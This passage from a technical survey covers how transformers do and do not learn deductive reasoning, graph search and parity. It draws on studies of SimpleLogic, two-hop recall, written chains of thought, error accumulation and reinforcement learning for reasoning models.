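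This procedure is called forward chaining, and the number of rounds it needs is the problem's depth, which is 3 here. Only one of the 66 rules has "dull" as its conclusion, so deleting that rule changes the answer to no.

Zhang and colleagues manually constructed parameters that make BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, carry out this procedure. In the standard 12-layer version, the first layer sorts the text into rules, and each later layer performs one round. For each condition of a rule, the model uses attention to look for a proven fact with the same adjective. The condition receives a truth value of at least 0.8 if there is such a fact and at most 0.2 otherwise.

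The network then adds the three truth values, counting any missing condition as true. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three conditions hold and at most 2.2 if any fails. The rule's output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 2.3 to 2.4, so the rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold, and small errors in the truth values don't change the result. The hand-built network solved every problem up to a depth of 10, and SimpleLogic goes no deeper than 6, so BERT can express forward chaining to the depth SimpleLogic requires.

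### What BERT learned instead

To find out whether it is also reachable, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on problems drawn in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. The answers-first method decides at random which adjectives will be true and then picks rules that agree with those decisions. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Each data set had 560,000 problems, spread evenly over depths 0 to 6. The accuracies on new problems were:

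| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining would score 100% in every row, so BERT had learned something else. Running too few rounds of forward chaining wouldn't explain the errors either, because accuracy would then be lowest on the deepest problems, and in the last row it rises from 53% at depth 2 to 69% at depth 6. Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. BERT then scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first method slightly so that more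 facts had several possible proofs.

One shortcut is to count the rules. Adding a rule never makes a provable fact unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer yes. In the rules-first data, the answer is yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues drew a new training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The network trained on this set did better on answers-first problems, scoring 68.1% at depth 6 instead of 57.3%. The original network did worse on balanced problems than on unbalanced ones, which confirms that it had been using the rule count.

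Removing every such cue is impractical. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. Also fixing the average rule length raises this to 97.5%, and fixing the number of rules as well raises it to 99.1%. Researchers would have to draw about 56 times as many problems as they keep to balance that last group by discarding surplus problems whose answer is yes.

This failure differs from the failures on parity, because near variants of forward chaining work quite well. Take a test set with equal numbers of provable and unprovable questions at each depth from 0 to 6, and a program that stops after a fixed number of rounds and answers no if it has found no proof. It gets every unprovable question right, along with the provable ones it has reached:

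| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 64% | 71% | 79% | 86% | 93% | 100% |

Each round of forward chaining adds seven percentage points of accuracy, so the rule resembles the staircase rules that networks learn in stages. On problems of depth 6 alone, the same program would stay at 50% until its last round. Forward chaining is therefore rigid on problems of equal depth but not on a mixture of depths. BERT trained on a mixture, so it could improve without finding the whole rule at once. But it could also improve by counting, which needs no lookups and is presumably easier to learn.

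Multiplication offers similar shortcuts. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied multiplication and logic puzzles, and argued that the language models of the time matched patterns from their training data instead of working through the steps. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, so a model can get it right without working out the rest. The middle digits depend on several products and carries. Errors also accumulate over a long calculation. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the answer, a 100-step calculation succeeds only about 37% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but when judging partial success, it still matters whether the correct digits were the easy ones.

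### Combining two stored facts

In SimpleLogic the facts and rules come with the question, but a language model often has to combine facts it stored during training, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to do this with invented facts. The 40,000 facts covered 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others.

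The training data included all the single facts and many two-step conclusions, but only conclusions drawn from 95% of the facts. One test used unseen conclusions from the same 95%. A harder test used conclusions from the remaining 5% of facts, which the network had seen individually but never in combination.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned more than 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on unseen conclusions had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after around 50 times as many steps, accuracy on the easier test was nearly perfect, a clear case of grokking. On the harder test, accuracy remained at zero even after 2 million steps.

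Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. The training data in this run included about 274,000 conclusions, 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts that could be combined. A network that memorises everything has to store these and the 40,000 facts, about 314,000 items. A network that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay therefore favours the two-step method in the long run. With 18 conclusions per fact the advantage is larger, and the network reached 96.7% on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at the same ratio made no such difference.

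The network needs two copies of a fact because each layer of a transformer has its own parameters. Wang and colleagues traced the network's internal steps and found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed the result to the upper layers, which looked up the second. A fact can serve as the second step only if the upper layers also store it. Storing it there helps during training only if the fact appears as the second step of some training conclusion, and the 5% of facts never did.

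Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to make comparisons, and these models could compare facts that had appeared only individually in training. Comparing two people's ages also takes two lookups, but neither depends on the other, so the same layers can perform both. The models' success is hard to reconcile with the idea that exactness is the obstacle, because "older than" is as exact a rule as "the birth year of the wife of".

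Large models show a similar weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes further training of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict this if earlier training had already stored the real fact where the second lookup happens. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise finds that models combine facts reliably when the second step stays within the training distribution and fail when it does not.

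An obvious remedy is to apply the same layers repeatedly, so that both steps can use the same copy of each fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes such a looped design. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined a transformer with shared parameters that had grokked this kind of task, and found that its circuit may not carry over to new facts as well as expected.

### Finding a path through a graph

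If every rule has only one condition, deduction amounts to finding a path through a graph. Each adjective is a point, each rule is an arrow between two points, and a proof is a path from a known fact to the queried one. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to name the next point on a path from a given start to a given goal. They generated new graphs throughout training so that the transformers couldn't rely on memorised answers.

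Searching a randomly drawn graph usually requires looking only one or two steps ahead, and longer searches are exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on such graphs did poorly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then designed a distribution of graphs in which every search length was equally common and simple cues didn't help. After training on 883 million examples of graphs with up to 41 points, a network with the same design searched almost perfectly on all the kinds of graph they tested. Another network, trained on searches of up to 12 steps, also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

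The balanced network had learned to search from every point at once. Suppose arrows run from A to B to C to D to E. One layer can find that C is reachable from A, D from B and E from C. The next layer joins the route from A to C with the route from C to E. The longest route the network can find doubles with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps. The trained network's joins were often shorter than they could have been, presumably because it had more layers than it needed. This helps explain why it didn't generalise to much longer searches.

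Saparov and colleagues gave eight-layer networks 236 million balanced examples and repeated each run from 14 random starts. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, they reached a plateau in the loss sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it. Letting the network write out its search reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained difficult.

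These runs are better evidence of a training problem than BERT's failure on SimpleLogic. The data were balanced and practically unlimited, and eight layers could in principle cover routes of 256 steps, far longer than any in graphs of this size. But the networks did not get off the loss plateau quickly enough. Longer training might have helped, as might starting with easy graphs, which Saparov and colleagues suggest trying.

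Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that data can also be too hard for a network to learn from. The task was to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this only for graphs whose diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between points, is at most 3^L. The limit is therefore 9 for two layers and 27 for three. Training graphs within the limit push the network toward the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network toward a shortcut that uses only the number of connections each point has. When they restricted the training data to graphs within the limit, both the simplified and ordinary transformers learned the exact algorithm.

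### How much reasoning fits in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information passes between positions only once per layer, which limits how many dependent steps fit in a single pass. If each layer performs one round of forward chaining, eight layers can perform about eight rounds. Joining rules in pairs, as in the path search, lets eight layers cover many more rounds, but this works well only for rules with one condition. If a rule has three conditions, and each is the conclusion of another rule with three conditions, joining these rules produces one with nine conditions, and repeating the process produces one with 27. There are also many more ways to combine rules that have several conditions.

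For Horn clauses in general, a transformer probably can't avoid this limit. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve problems of every size, unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's size. This limits what a transformer can express, so failure on problems beyond the limit isn't evidence about gradient descent.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, returned to SimpleLogic and varied the number of layers. They trained small transformers on rules-first problems of depth 0 to 6 and also tested them on answers-first problems. They took three main measures to discourage shortcuts:

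- Many problems received a near twin with the opposite answer. To make one, a program might remove a rule that the proof needs and add a similar but useless one, so that simple counts hardly change.
- Every position in the problem could read every other position, as in BERT but not in most language models.
- The network trained on written derivations as well as answers. It could not see the derivation when it gave its direct answer, so the answer still came from a single pass.

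With all three measures, direct answers on answers-first problems became almost perfect as the number of layers grew:

| Layers | Trained with derivations, tested at depth 0–6 | Trained with derivations, tested at depth 7–12 | Trained on answers only, tested at depth 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 93.2% | – |

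The last column shows that more layers do not help if training can't make use of them. The networks in that column trained with the other two measures but without the derivations. The 16-layer network scored only 52.3% on new problems of the kind it had trained on, so its failure was not limited to generalising to other kinds of problem. A network with the same number of layers scored 99.9% on those problems when it trained with derivations. Parameters for an almost perfect solution therefore existed, and gradient descent found them when the training signal included the intermediate steps.

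The effect of adding twins also depended on whether networks trained on derivations. Among networks that trained on answers only, twins lowered accuracy on rules-first problems by an average of 27.5 percentage points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that without shortcuts these networks had no useful signal left to learn from. A network could still beat guessing by running fewer rounds, but even one round requires learning to match conditions with facts, and a yes-or-no answer apparently gives little guidance for that. Among networks that also trained on derivations, twins had no significant effect on rules-first problems and improved accuracy on answers-first problems by about seven points.

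Other alternatives to extra layers were less effective. Attention heads read from the input in parallel, and increasing their number from 4 to 16 raised an eight-layer network's score on answers-first problems from 85.7% to 90.6%. Training the network four times as long gave 87.2%. When both designs included a standard component that processes each position separately, applying a single layer eight times scored 95.9%, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers. This fits forward chaining, which repeats the same operation in every round.

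One small training setting mattered more than any of these. Transformers rescale their activations between operations, using trainable parameters that developers usually exempt from weight decay. When Vompa and Tammet exempted them, every version of the network stayed close to 50%, even with derivations. The same designs scored between 97% and 99.7% on rules-first problems when weight decay applied to those parameters too. A researcher who had tried only the usual setting could easily have concluded that gradient descent cannot learn deduction.

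On answers-first problems, a single pass needed 48 layers to stay consistently within one percentage point of written reasoning at every depth up to 6. It is unclear why the networks needed so many. Eight layers are enough for six rounds in Zhang and colleagues' construction, though Vompa and Tammet's networks were narrower and mostly lacked a component that the construction uses. Measurements of internal activations suggest a mixture of methods. When every rule had one condition, the networks often settled on an answer in fewer layers than the number of rounds, as if they were joining rules. With three conditions per rule, they took about one layer per round.

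These were the small eight-layer networks, with about 2 million parameters. They also received labels marking each word as a fact, a condition or a conclusion, which ordinary text lacks.

### What large models manage without writing

General-purpose models do much worse on these problems when they have to answer immediately. Vompa and Tammet tested several open models with about 30 billion parameters. On answers-first problems, their direct answers were no better than guessing from depth 2 onwards. One of them, Qwen 3, scored above 90% when it could write out its steps, so it could apply the rules, but not in a single pass.

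Models do better on questions about familiar facts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, published measurements in January 2026 using questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The models had to answer at once:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
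|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Random guesses at such questions would almost never be right, so these scores are well above chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so a newer model is not always better at this. All three models date from 2025, and later ones may manage more steps. The developers have not published how many layers the three models have, so it is hard to say whether depth limits them.

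A correct answer to such a question can also come from a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text, without recalling that she was born in 1984. Yang and colleagues exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together during training. Greenblatt wrote a new set of questions, also to avoid successes that come from memorisation.

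### Separating depth, data and training

Defenders of neural networks can reply to all these failures that the fault lies with the fixed number of layers or with skewed data, and not with training by small steps in a continuous space. Whether this is right depends on the experiment. The most informative ones change one possible cause and keep the others fixed:

| Possible cause | Experiment that tests it | Result |
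|---|---|---|
| Too few layers | Build a solution by hand with the same number of layers | BERT can express forward chaining to depth 10 |
| Too few layers | Add layers and keep the training method | No improvement from answers alone, large improvement with derivations |
| Skewed data | Keep the network and rebalance the problems | Better results on SimpleLogic, almost perfect search on small graphs |
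| Weak training signal | Keep the layers and problems and add derivations | 53.9% becomes 96.6% with 16 layers |
| Difficult optimisation | Use balanced, unlimited data and enough layers, then enlarge the problem | Fewer and fewer runs learn graph search |

Network depth cannot explain Zhang and colleagues' result, since they had a 12-layer solution. Skewed data explain part of it, but balancing one cue raised accuracy on depth-6 problems only to 68%. Testing a network on problems too deep for its number of layers would not separate the causes, because every explanation predicts failure there.

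The reply is strongest for two-step recall, because the network's layers cannot share facts and nothing in the training data pushes it to store the held-out facts twice. The reply is weakest for graph search, where Saparov and colleagues removed the skew and provided enough layers, yet training still failed more often on larger graphs. The graph-search results support the objection only in a limited form, that gradient descent becomes unreliable as problems grow, since the same method did find an exact search procedure on smaller graphs.

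Vompa and Tammet's comparison with and without derivations is the most direct test of whether rules of this kind are out of reach. Both networks were trained by gradient descent in a continuous space, so that cannot be why only one of them learned. The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is a good way to search, however. All these studies used some form of it, and none tested it against another way of searching for the same parameters, the kind of test Gaunt and colleagues ran for small programs. Another useful experiment would be to start training from Zhang and colleagues' hand-built parameters. If the network stayed there, the difficulty would lie in finding the rule. If it drifted towards predicting from the number of rules, the loss itself would favour that shortcut, as it did in Lan and colleagues' work on counting letters.

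## Learning to reason by writing out the steps, from 2022

Qwen 3 could apply SimpleLogic's rules reliably only when it wrote out its steps, and the same difference appears in arithmetic. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) cites an experiment by Maxwell Nye and colleagues on adding eight-digit numbers. A model trained on written calculations was more than 99% accurate, while one trained on answers alone was about 35% accurate. Researchers often call the space for these written steps a scratchpad.

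Writing out the steps could help in two ways. It lets a network compute things that it can't compute in a single pass, and it can let gradient descent reach a rule that the network could already express. Parity is a good test of the second effect, because even a shallow transformer can express it in one pass.

### Thirty bits, two symbols at a time

To find the parity of 30 bits step by step, a network first writes the XOR of the first two bits. It then writes the XOR of that result and the third bit, and continues this way through the last bit. The 29th symbol it writes is the answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, it would write 1, 0, 1.

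In the simplest form of training, called teacher forcing, the network receives the correct earlier symbols at every step. The loss adds up the errors on all 29 symbols, so training consists of 29 separate problems, and in each one the network has to find which two earlier symbols to combine. At the last step there are 58 earlier symbols (30 bits and 28 results), which form 1,653 pairs. If we treat the pairs as uncorrelated, the formula for hidden parities puts the typical signal at about 1/41 of the gradient's size, compared with 1/33,000 for an unknown parity of 30 bits without written steps. Making the signal as large as the sampling error therefore takes a batch of about 1,700 examples, compared with a billion without the steps.

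Each XOR is still a rigid rule, but it is small enough for gradient descent to find. Each step the network learns also lowers its loss, so the loss is lower after it has learned ten of the 29 steps than after nine. When the network is trained on answers alone, learning only some of the steps doesn't lower the loss.

### What the theorems assume

Wies and colleagues proved that training a network on intermediate steps can make an unlearnable problem learnable. In their version of the task, the answer is the parity of half of the input bits, and the network has to learn which half. It writes the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on until it reaches the answer. The proof covers a wide recurrent network in which only the recurrent weights are trained, with teacher forcing.

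The theorem requires each symbol to be the sign of a simple polynomial in a few earlier symbols. XOR meets this requirement because, if s is the number of 1s among two bits, 1 − 4s + 2s² is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ. The theorem's training time grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the number of symbols each step depends on. The theorem therefore guarantees efficient learning for a chain of two-bit steps, but not for a single step that combines half the input.

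The result extends to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such a computation can be built from a manageable number of logic gates, and the network can write the output of each gate as a step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these problems from answers alone, so other learning methods would also need the information in the steps.

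Noisy parities show this. Suppose each of the 29 XORs has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, and later steps build on the mistake. The final label is then wrong in about 22% of examples, although each written symbol still agrees with the XOR of its two predecessors 99% of the time. Gaussian elimination fails on labels like these, but *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that access to the steps can make the problem tractable.

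Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT on 32-bit inputs, of which 16 bits mattered. A transformer learned the task easily when it was trained with the intermediate steps, but without them it learned nothing about the task in more than two million training updates.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing, it learns any hidden parity in a single large step of gradient descent. However, they built XOR into the network. Its attention averages two symbols, each +1 or −1, and a fixed function turns an average of +1 or −1 into +1 and an average of 0 into −1, which is the product of the two symbols. The network only has to learn which two positions to read from. Attention starts out evenly spread, and the gradient is largest for the two correct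 positions, so one large step moves nearly all the attention there.

Without teacher forcing, the network has to build on its own earlier outputs, which are useless at first. Kim and Suzuki still graded every step against the correct symbol, but they also needed a filter that runs the network on extra random inputs and sets the later outputs to zero until the previous level of pairs produces informative results. The network then learns one level per training step, so 32 relevant bits take five steps.

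In their experiments on 64-bit inputs with 32 relevant bits, a network trained only on answers stayed at chance. A second network was graded on its steps but had neither the correct earlier symbols nor a filter. It improved on the steps but never beat chance on the answer. Networks succeeded when trained with either the filter or teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier symbols.

These theorems concern hidden subsets of the bits. For the parity of all the bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better upper bound on the error when the model writes out its steps than when it doesn't. The weaker bound doesn't prove that learning in one pass fails, since the true error could be well below it.

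Many other theorems about written steps concern only what a transformer can express. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, for example, showed that a transformer with a polynomial number of written steps can compute anything a computer can compute in polynomial time. Each symbol the transformer writes becomes input for another pass through its layers. These extra passes matter for deep deductions, but they don't explain the benefit for parity, and we can't tell from them whether training will find the right parameters.

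### Which scratchpads make a rule learnable

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of which steps a transformer can learn. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs, reveal something useful about the answer. If the answer is the parity of three particular bits out of 50, the degree is 3, because any two of those bits reveal nothing about it. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as inputs grow.

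The main test uses a graph that is either one large ring or two rings half its size. The network has to decide whether two points are connected. If each small ring has n points, any n − 1 of the connections look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. The amount of training that larger transformers needed also increased rapidly as the rings grew.

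Only part of the conjecture has a proof. Abbe and colleagues proved that training fails on a variant with one ring or three. Their proof applies to transformers with random starting weights and gradients averaged over all the data, with either limited precision or added noise. The measure also misses some difficulties. It assumes that the symbol counts are available, so it treats the parity of a whole input as easy, because the number of 1s determines it. However, Hahn and Rofin found that transformers struggle with full parity on long inputs.

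The kind of scratchpad makes a large difference:

| Scratchpad | What training supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Space to write, with feedback only on the answer | Fails on the ring variant, by an extension of the proof |
| Educated | The correct steps | Learns the rings and parity, but can fail on longer chains of steps |
| Inductive | The correct steps, each computed from the question and the latest state only | Learns the tasks and handles longer chains better |

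If the scratchpad contains a running parity, each new symbol depends on two others, so the degree falls to 2. For the rings, the network can write down the points it visits as it follows the connections, which reduces the degree to 3.

A network that learns to write out the steps can still fail when a problem needs more of them. Abbe and colleagues trained a network to follow paths of 6 connections and tested it on paths of 12, in graphs of the same total size. With an educated scratchpad, the network was perfect on the training lengths but failed on the longer paths. An inductive scratchpad hides earlier states from the network and renumbers the positions after each step, so every step looks like the first. This allowed the network to generalise to the longer paths. Inductive scratchpads also allowed networks to generalise from 30 bits to between 50 and 55 on parity, and from 10 digits to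 18 on addition. Both tasks required random spaces in the input, so part of the improvement depends on a convenient format.

### Who supplies the steps?

All the positive results so far rely on someone who already knows how to break the problem down. For a hidden parity, the correct steps reveal which bits matter. The theorems show that gradient descent can learn a rigid rule from a worked solution, but not that it can discover the solution itself.

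Language models train on many solutions that people have written out, but the share of examples that show the steps matters. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers on parity problems with up to 50 bits, where some answers showed the steps and others didn't. When fewer than about a third of the answers showed the steps, a model that always wrote its most probable next symbol did no better than guessing.

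For a model that can't compute parity in one pass, the threshold of one third follows from the mixture of examples. A worked answer begins with the first bit, while an unworked answer is a single symbol that equals the first bit half the time. If a share p of the examples are worked, then after writing the first bit the model is more likely to continue than to stop when p exceeds (1 − p)/2, which means when p is above one third.

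Below the threshold, the model still learns the steps. If a quarter of the examples are worked and the model samples its symbols at random, it writes a full solution about a quarter of the time, and those solutions are correct. It guesses on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%. Rewarding correct answers can then make the full solutions more common, as Tsilivis and colleagues also showed, but only if worked examples are not exponentially rare to begin with.

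Training on easier problems first can partly replace worked solutions. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on parity in phases, with one bit varying in the first phase, two in the second, and so on. The network's internal activations from each phase became an extra input to the next, as a "thought" made of continuous numbers instead of a written symbol. A one-layer transformer stayed almost perfectly accurate through all 20 phases. Without the thoughts, accuracy declined steadily over the same phases, and training on the full problem from the start never did better than guessing.

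Nobody labelled the thoughts, but ordering the problems from short to long provided much of the information that labels would have. The answer to a problem with five varying bits is exactly the intermediate result needed to solve a problem with six. Ordering problems this way requires less knowledge than writing out solutions, and the method also worked for addition and for finding connections in graphs. The theorem behind the method relies on the strong assumption that every earlier thought still encodes its parity perfectly. In practice, later training could damage earlier thoughts, so Gatmiry and colleagues returned the network to earlier phases when its accuracy on them fell.

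Training on an easier task can also give a model the operation that a longer task repeats. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a transformer trained to tell whether a string of a's and b's begins and ends with the same letter. The transformer can solve parity without more training when it is applied repeatedly to its own results, though the researchers had to devise the procedure for doing this.

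Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that rewards for correct answers alone can teach a simplified transformer to follow a chain, if it starts with a slight preference for moving forwards and the training data include short chains. The negative result on agnostic scratchpads doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a random start and a task with no easy cases.

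Written steps can also serve as a temporary aid. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with several layers can learn a hidden parity from written steps that are gradually removed during training, until it answers in a single pass. For this rule, then, the written steps are essential only as a training signal.

### Rounding each step to a symbol

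A language model gives every possible next symbol a probability and then chooses one. If it chooses the correct symbol, the next step receives that symbol whether its probability was 80% or 99%. Writing out the steps therefore removes small internal errors, much as a digital circuit restores a slightly weak voltage to a clean 0 or 1.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare this with continuous thoughts, which pass their errors on. Their first theorem, that small errors never change a written chain, is close to true by definition, since they define a small error as one that leaves the chosen symbol unchanged. The second gives the expected squared error after M continuous steps. If each step adds the same amount of random noise and multiplies earlier errors by L, the total is (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²) times the squared error from one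 step. Over 29 steps, this gives:

| Effect of each step on earlier errors | Total squared error, relative to one step |
|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% | 5 times |
| Leaves them unchanged | 29 times |
| Enlarges them by 10% | About 1,200 times |

Continuous reasoning doesn't have to go wrong over time, because a network that shrinks errors keeps the total error bounded. But shrinking errors also shrinks the gradient, as Bengio and colleagues proved for recurrent networks. At the extreme, choosing a symbol removes small errors completely, along with the gradient through the choice. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by giving every symbol its own label, so the training signal never has to pass back through a choice. Gatmiry and colleagues' continuous thoughts let a gradient through, so their method can learn from answers alone.

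Rounding is a disadvantage when a problem requires search, because a written symbol commits the model to one option, whereas a continuous thought can represent several. Zou and colleagues cite results for Coconut, a method that replaces written steps with continuous ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, written steps scored 42.9% and Coconut 34.1%. On ProsQA, which tests planning through a network of facts, written steps scored 77.5% and Coconut 97.0%. But Coconut's training started from written solutions and replaced their steps in stages. Without those stages, Coconut scored only 14.4% on GSM8K.

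Other experiments support keeping at least some written symbols. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) reports that models performed best when they were trained with continuous thoughts but wrote ordinary symbols when used. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026), a model that wrote out only selected parts of its reasoning withstood added noise better than Coconut did. Numbers, where a small error matters most, made up a larger share of what the selective model wrote.

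The same rounding carries large errors forward. Once an error is big enough to change the chosen symbol, the next step starts from the wrong symbol as if it were correct. In a running parity, every later symbol is then wrong until another mistake reverses the error. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered intermediate values in a model's working. The later steps followed the altered value when the test succeeded, and the most common reason for failure was that the model had used a shortcut.

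### How errors add up, and what checking changes

If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 29 steps are right about 75% of the time (0.99²⁹). At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 97%. Wies and colleagues' theorem uses a simpler upper bound on the chance of any mistake, the sum of the error rates, which is 29% at 99% per step and 2.9% at 99.9%. In parity, two mistakes cancel, so at 99% per step the final answer is right about 78% of the time.

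Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter a lot in long chains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps at which a model's chance of finishing without a mistake falls to 50%. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects its mistakes, but their experiments show that neither assumption can be relied on.

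In one experiment, models received a list of words with a number for each, then had to give the running total as words were named one at a time. The task required no planning or recall of facts. When the models had to answer immediately at each step, the best of those tested, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps.

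Accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Models made more new errors when their earlier answers contained more errors, and this was true even of larger models. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect. The best of them at the time, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response, which corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 99.97% per step.

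Checking can make up for imperfect steps. Suppose a model checks each step, never rejects a correct one, and redoes the rejected steps with a fresh chance of success:

| Accuracy of a single attempt | Errors the check catches | All 29 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 75% |
| 99% | Half | 86% |
| 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 99.9% | None | 97% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten thus helps about as much as making the steps ten times more reliable. It helps much less if the model repeats the same mistake on retrying, or if the check fails for the same reason the step did. Checking only the final answer can also work, but then the model has to find the faulty step or redo the whole chain.

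A model needs to backtrack when valid steps lead to a dead end. In a graph search, for example, it may follow real connections that don't reach the goal, and then have to return to an earlier point and choose another route. A model that writes from left to right can't erase the failed attempt, so it also has to learn to ignore it. Teacher forcing on clean solutions gives it no practice at this, because the training text doesn't include the model's own mistakes. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same gap in discrete diffusion models, which produce an answer by repeatedly revising many symbols at once. To practice recovering from mistakes, a model has to train either on worked examples that include errors and corrections or on its own attempts.

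## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, and language models have learned from their own attempts on a large scale since then. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

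The method is easiest to apply in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, so nobody has to supply the steps. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that passed.

### A slope for an all-or-nothing reward

Training uses gradient descent to increase the expected value of this reward, which is the probability that the model solves the problem. This probability changes smoothly with the parameters because the probability of every symbol does. A small change in the parameters can make the model write exactly the same solution a little more or less often. Gradient descent can't work directly on the reward for a single solution, because a solution with one wrong step usually earns 0, the same as nonsense, and no gradient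 can pass back through the choice of a symbol.

Suppose a model writes a correct solution 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, and one parameter sets these odds through the standard S-shaped function. The expected reward is 0.2, and its slope is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Training can estimate the slope from samples alone. For each sample, it multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of that solution's probability grows with the parameter. The rate is 0.8 for the correct solution, which turns up 20% of the time, and wrong solutions contribute nothing, so the average is again 0.16. Adding 0.16 to the parameter raises the success rate to 22.7%. (This is gradient descent with minus the expected reward as the loss.)

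The slope shrinks with the success rate. At one success in a million attempts it is about one millionth, and the estimate is exactly zero unless a sample happens to succeed:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 16 attempts include a success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |

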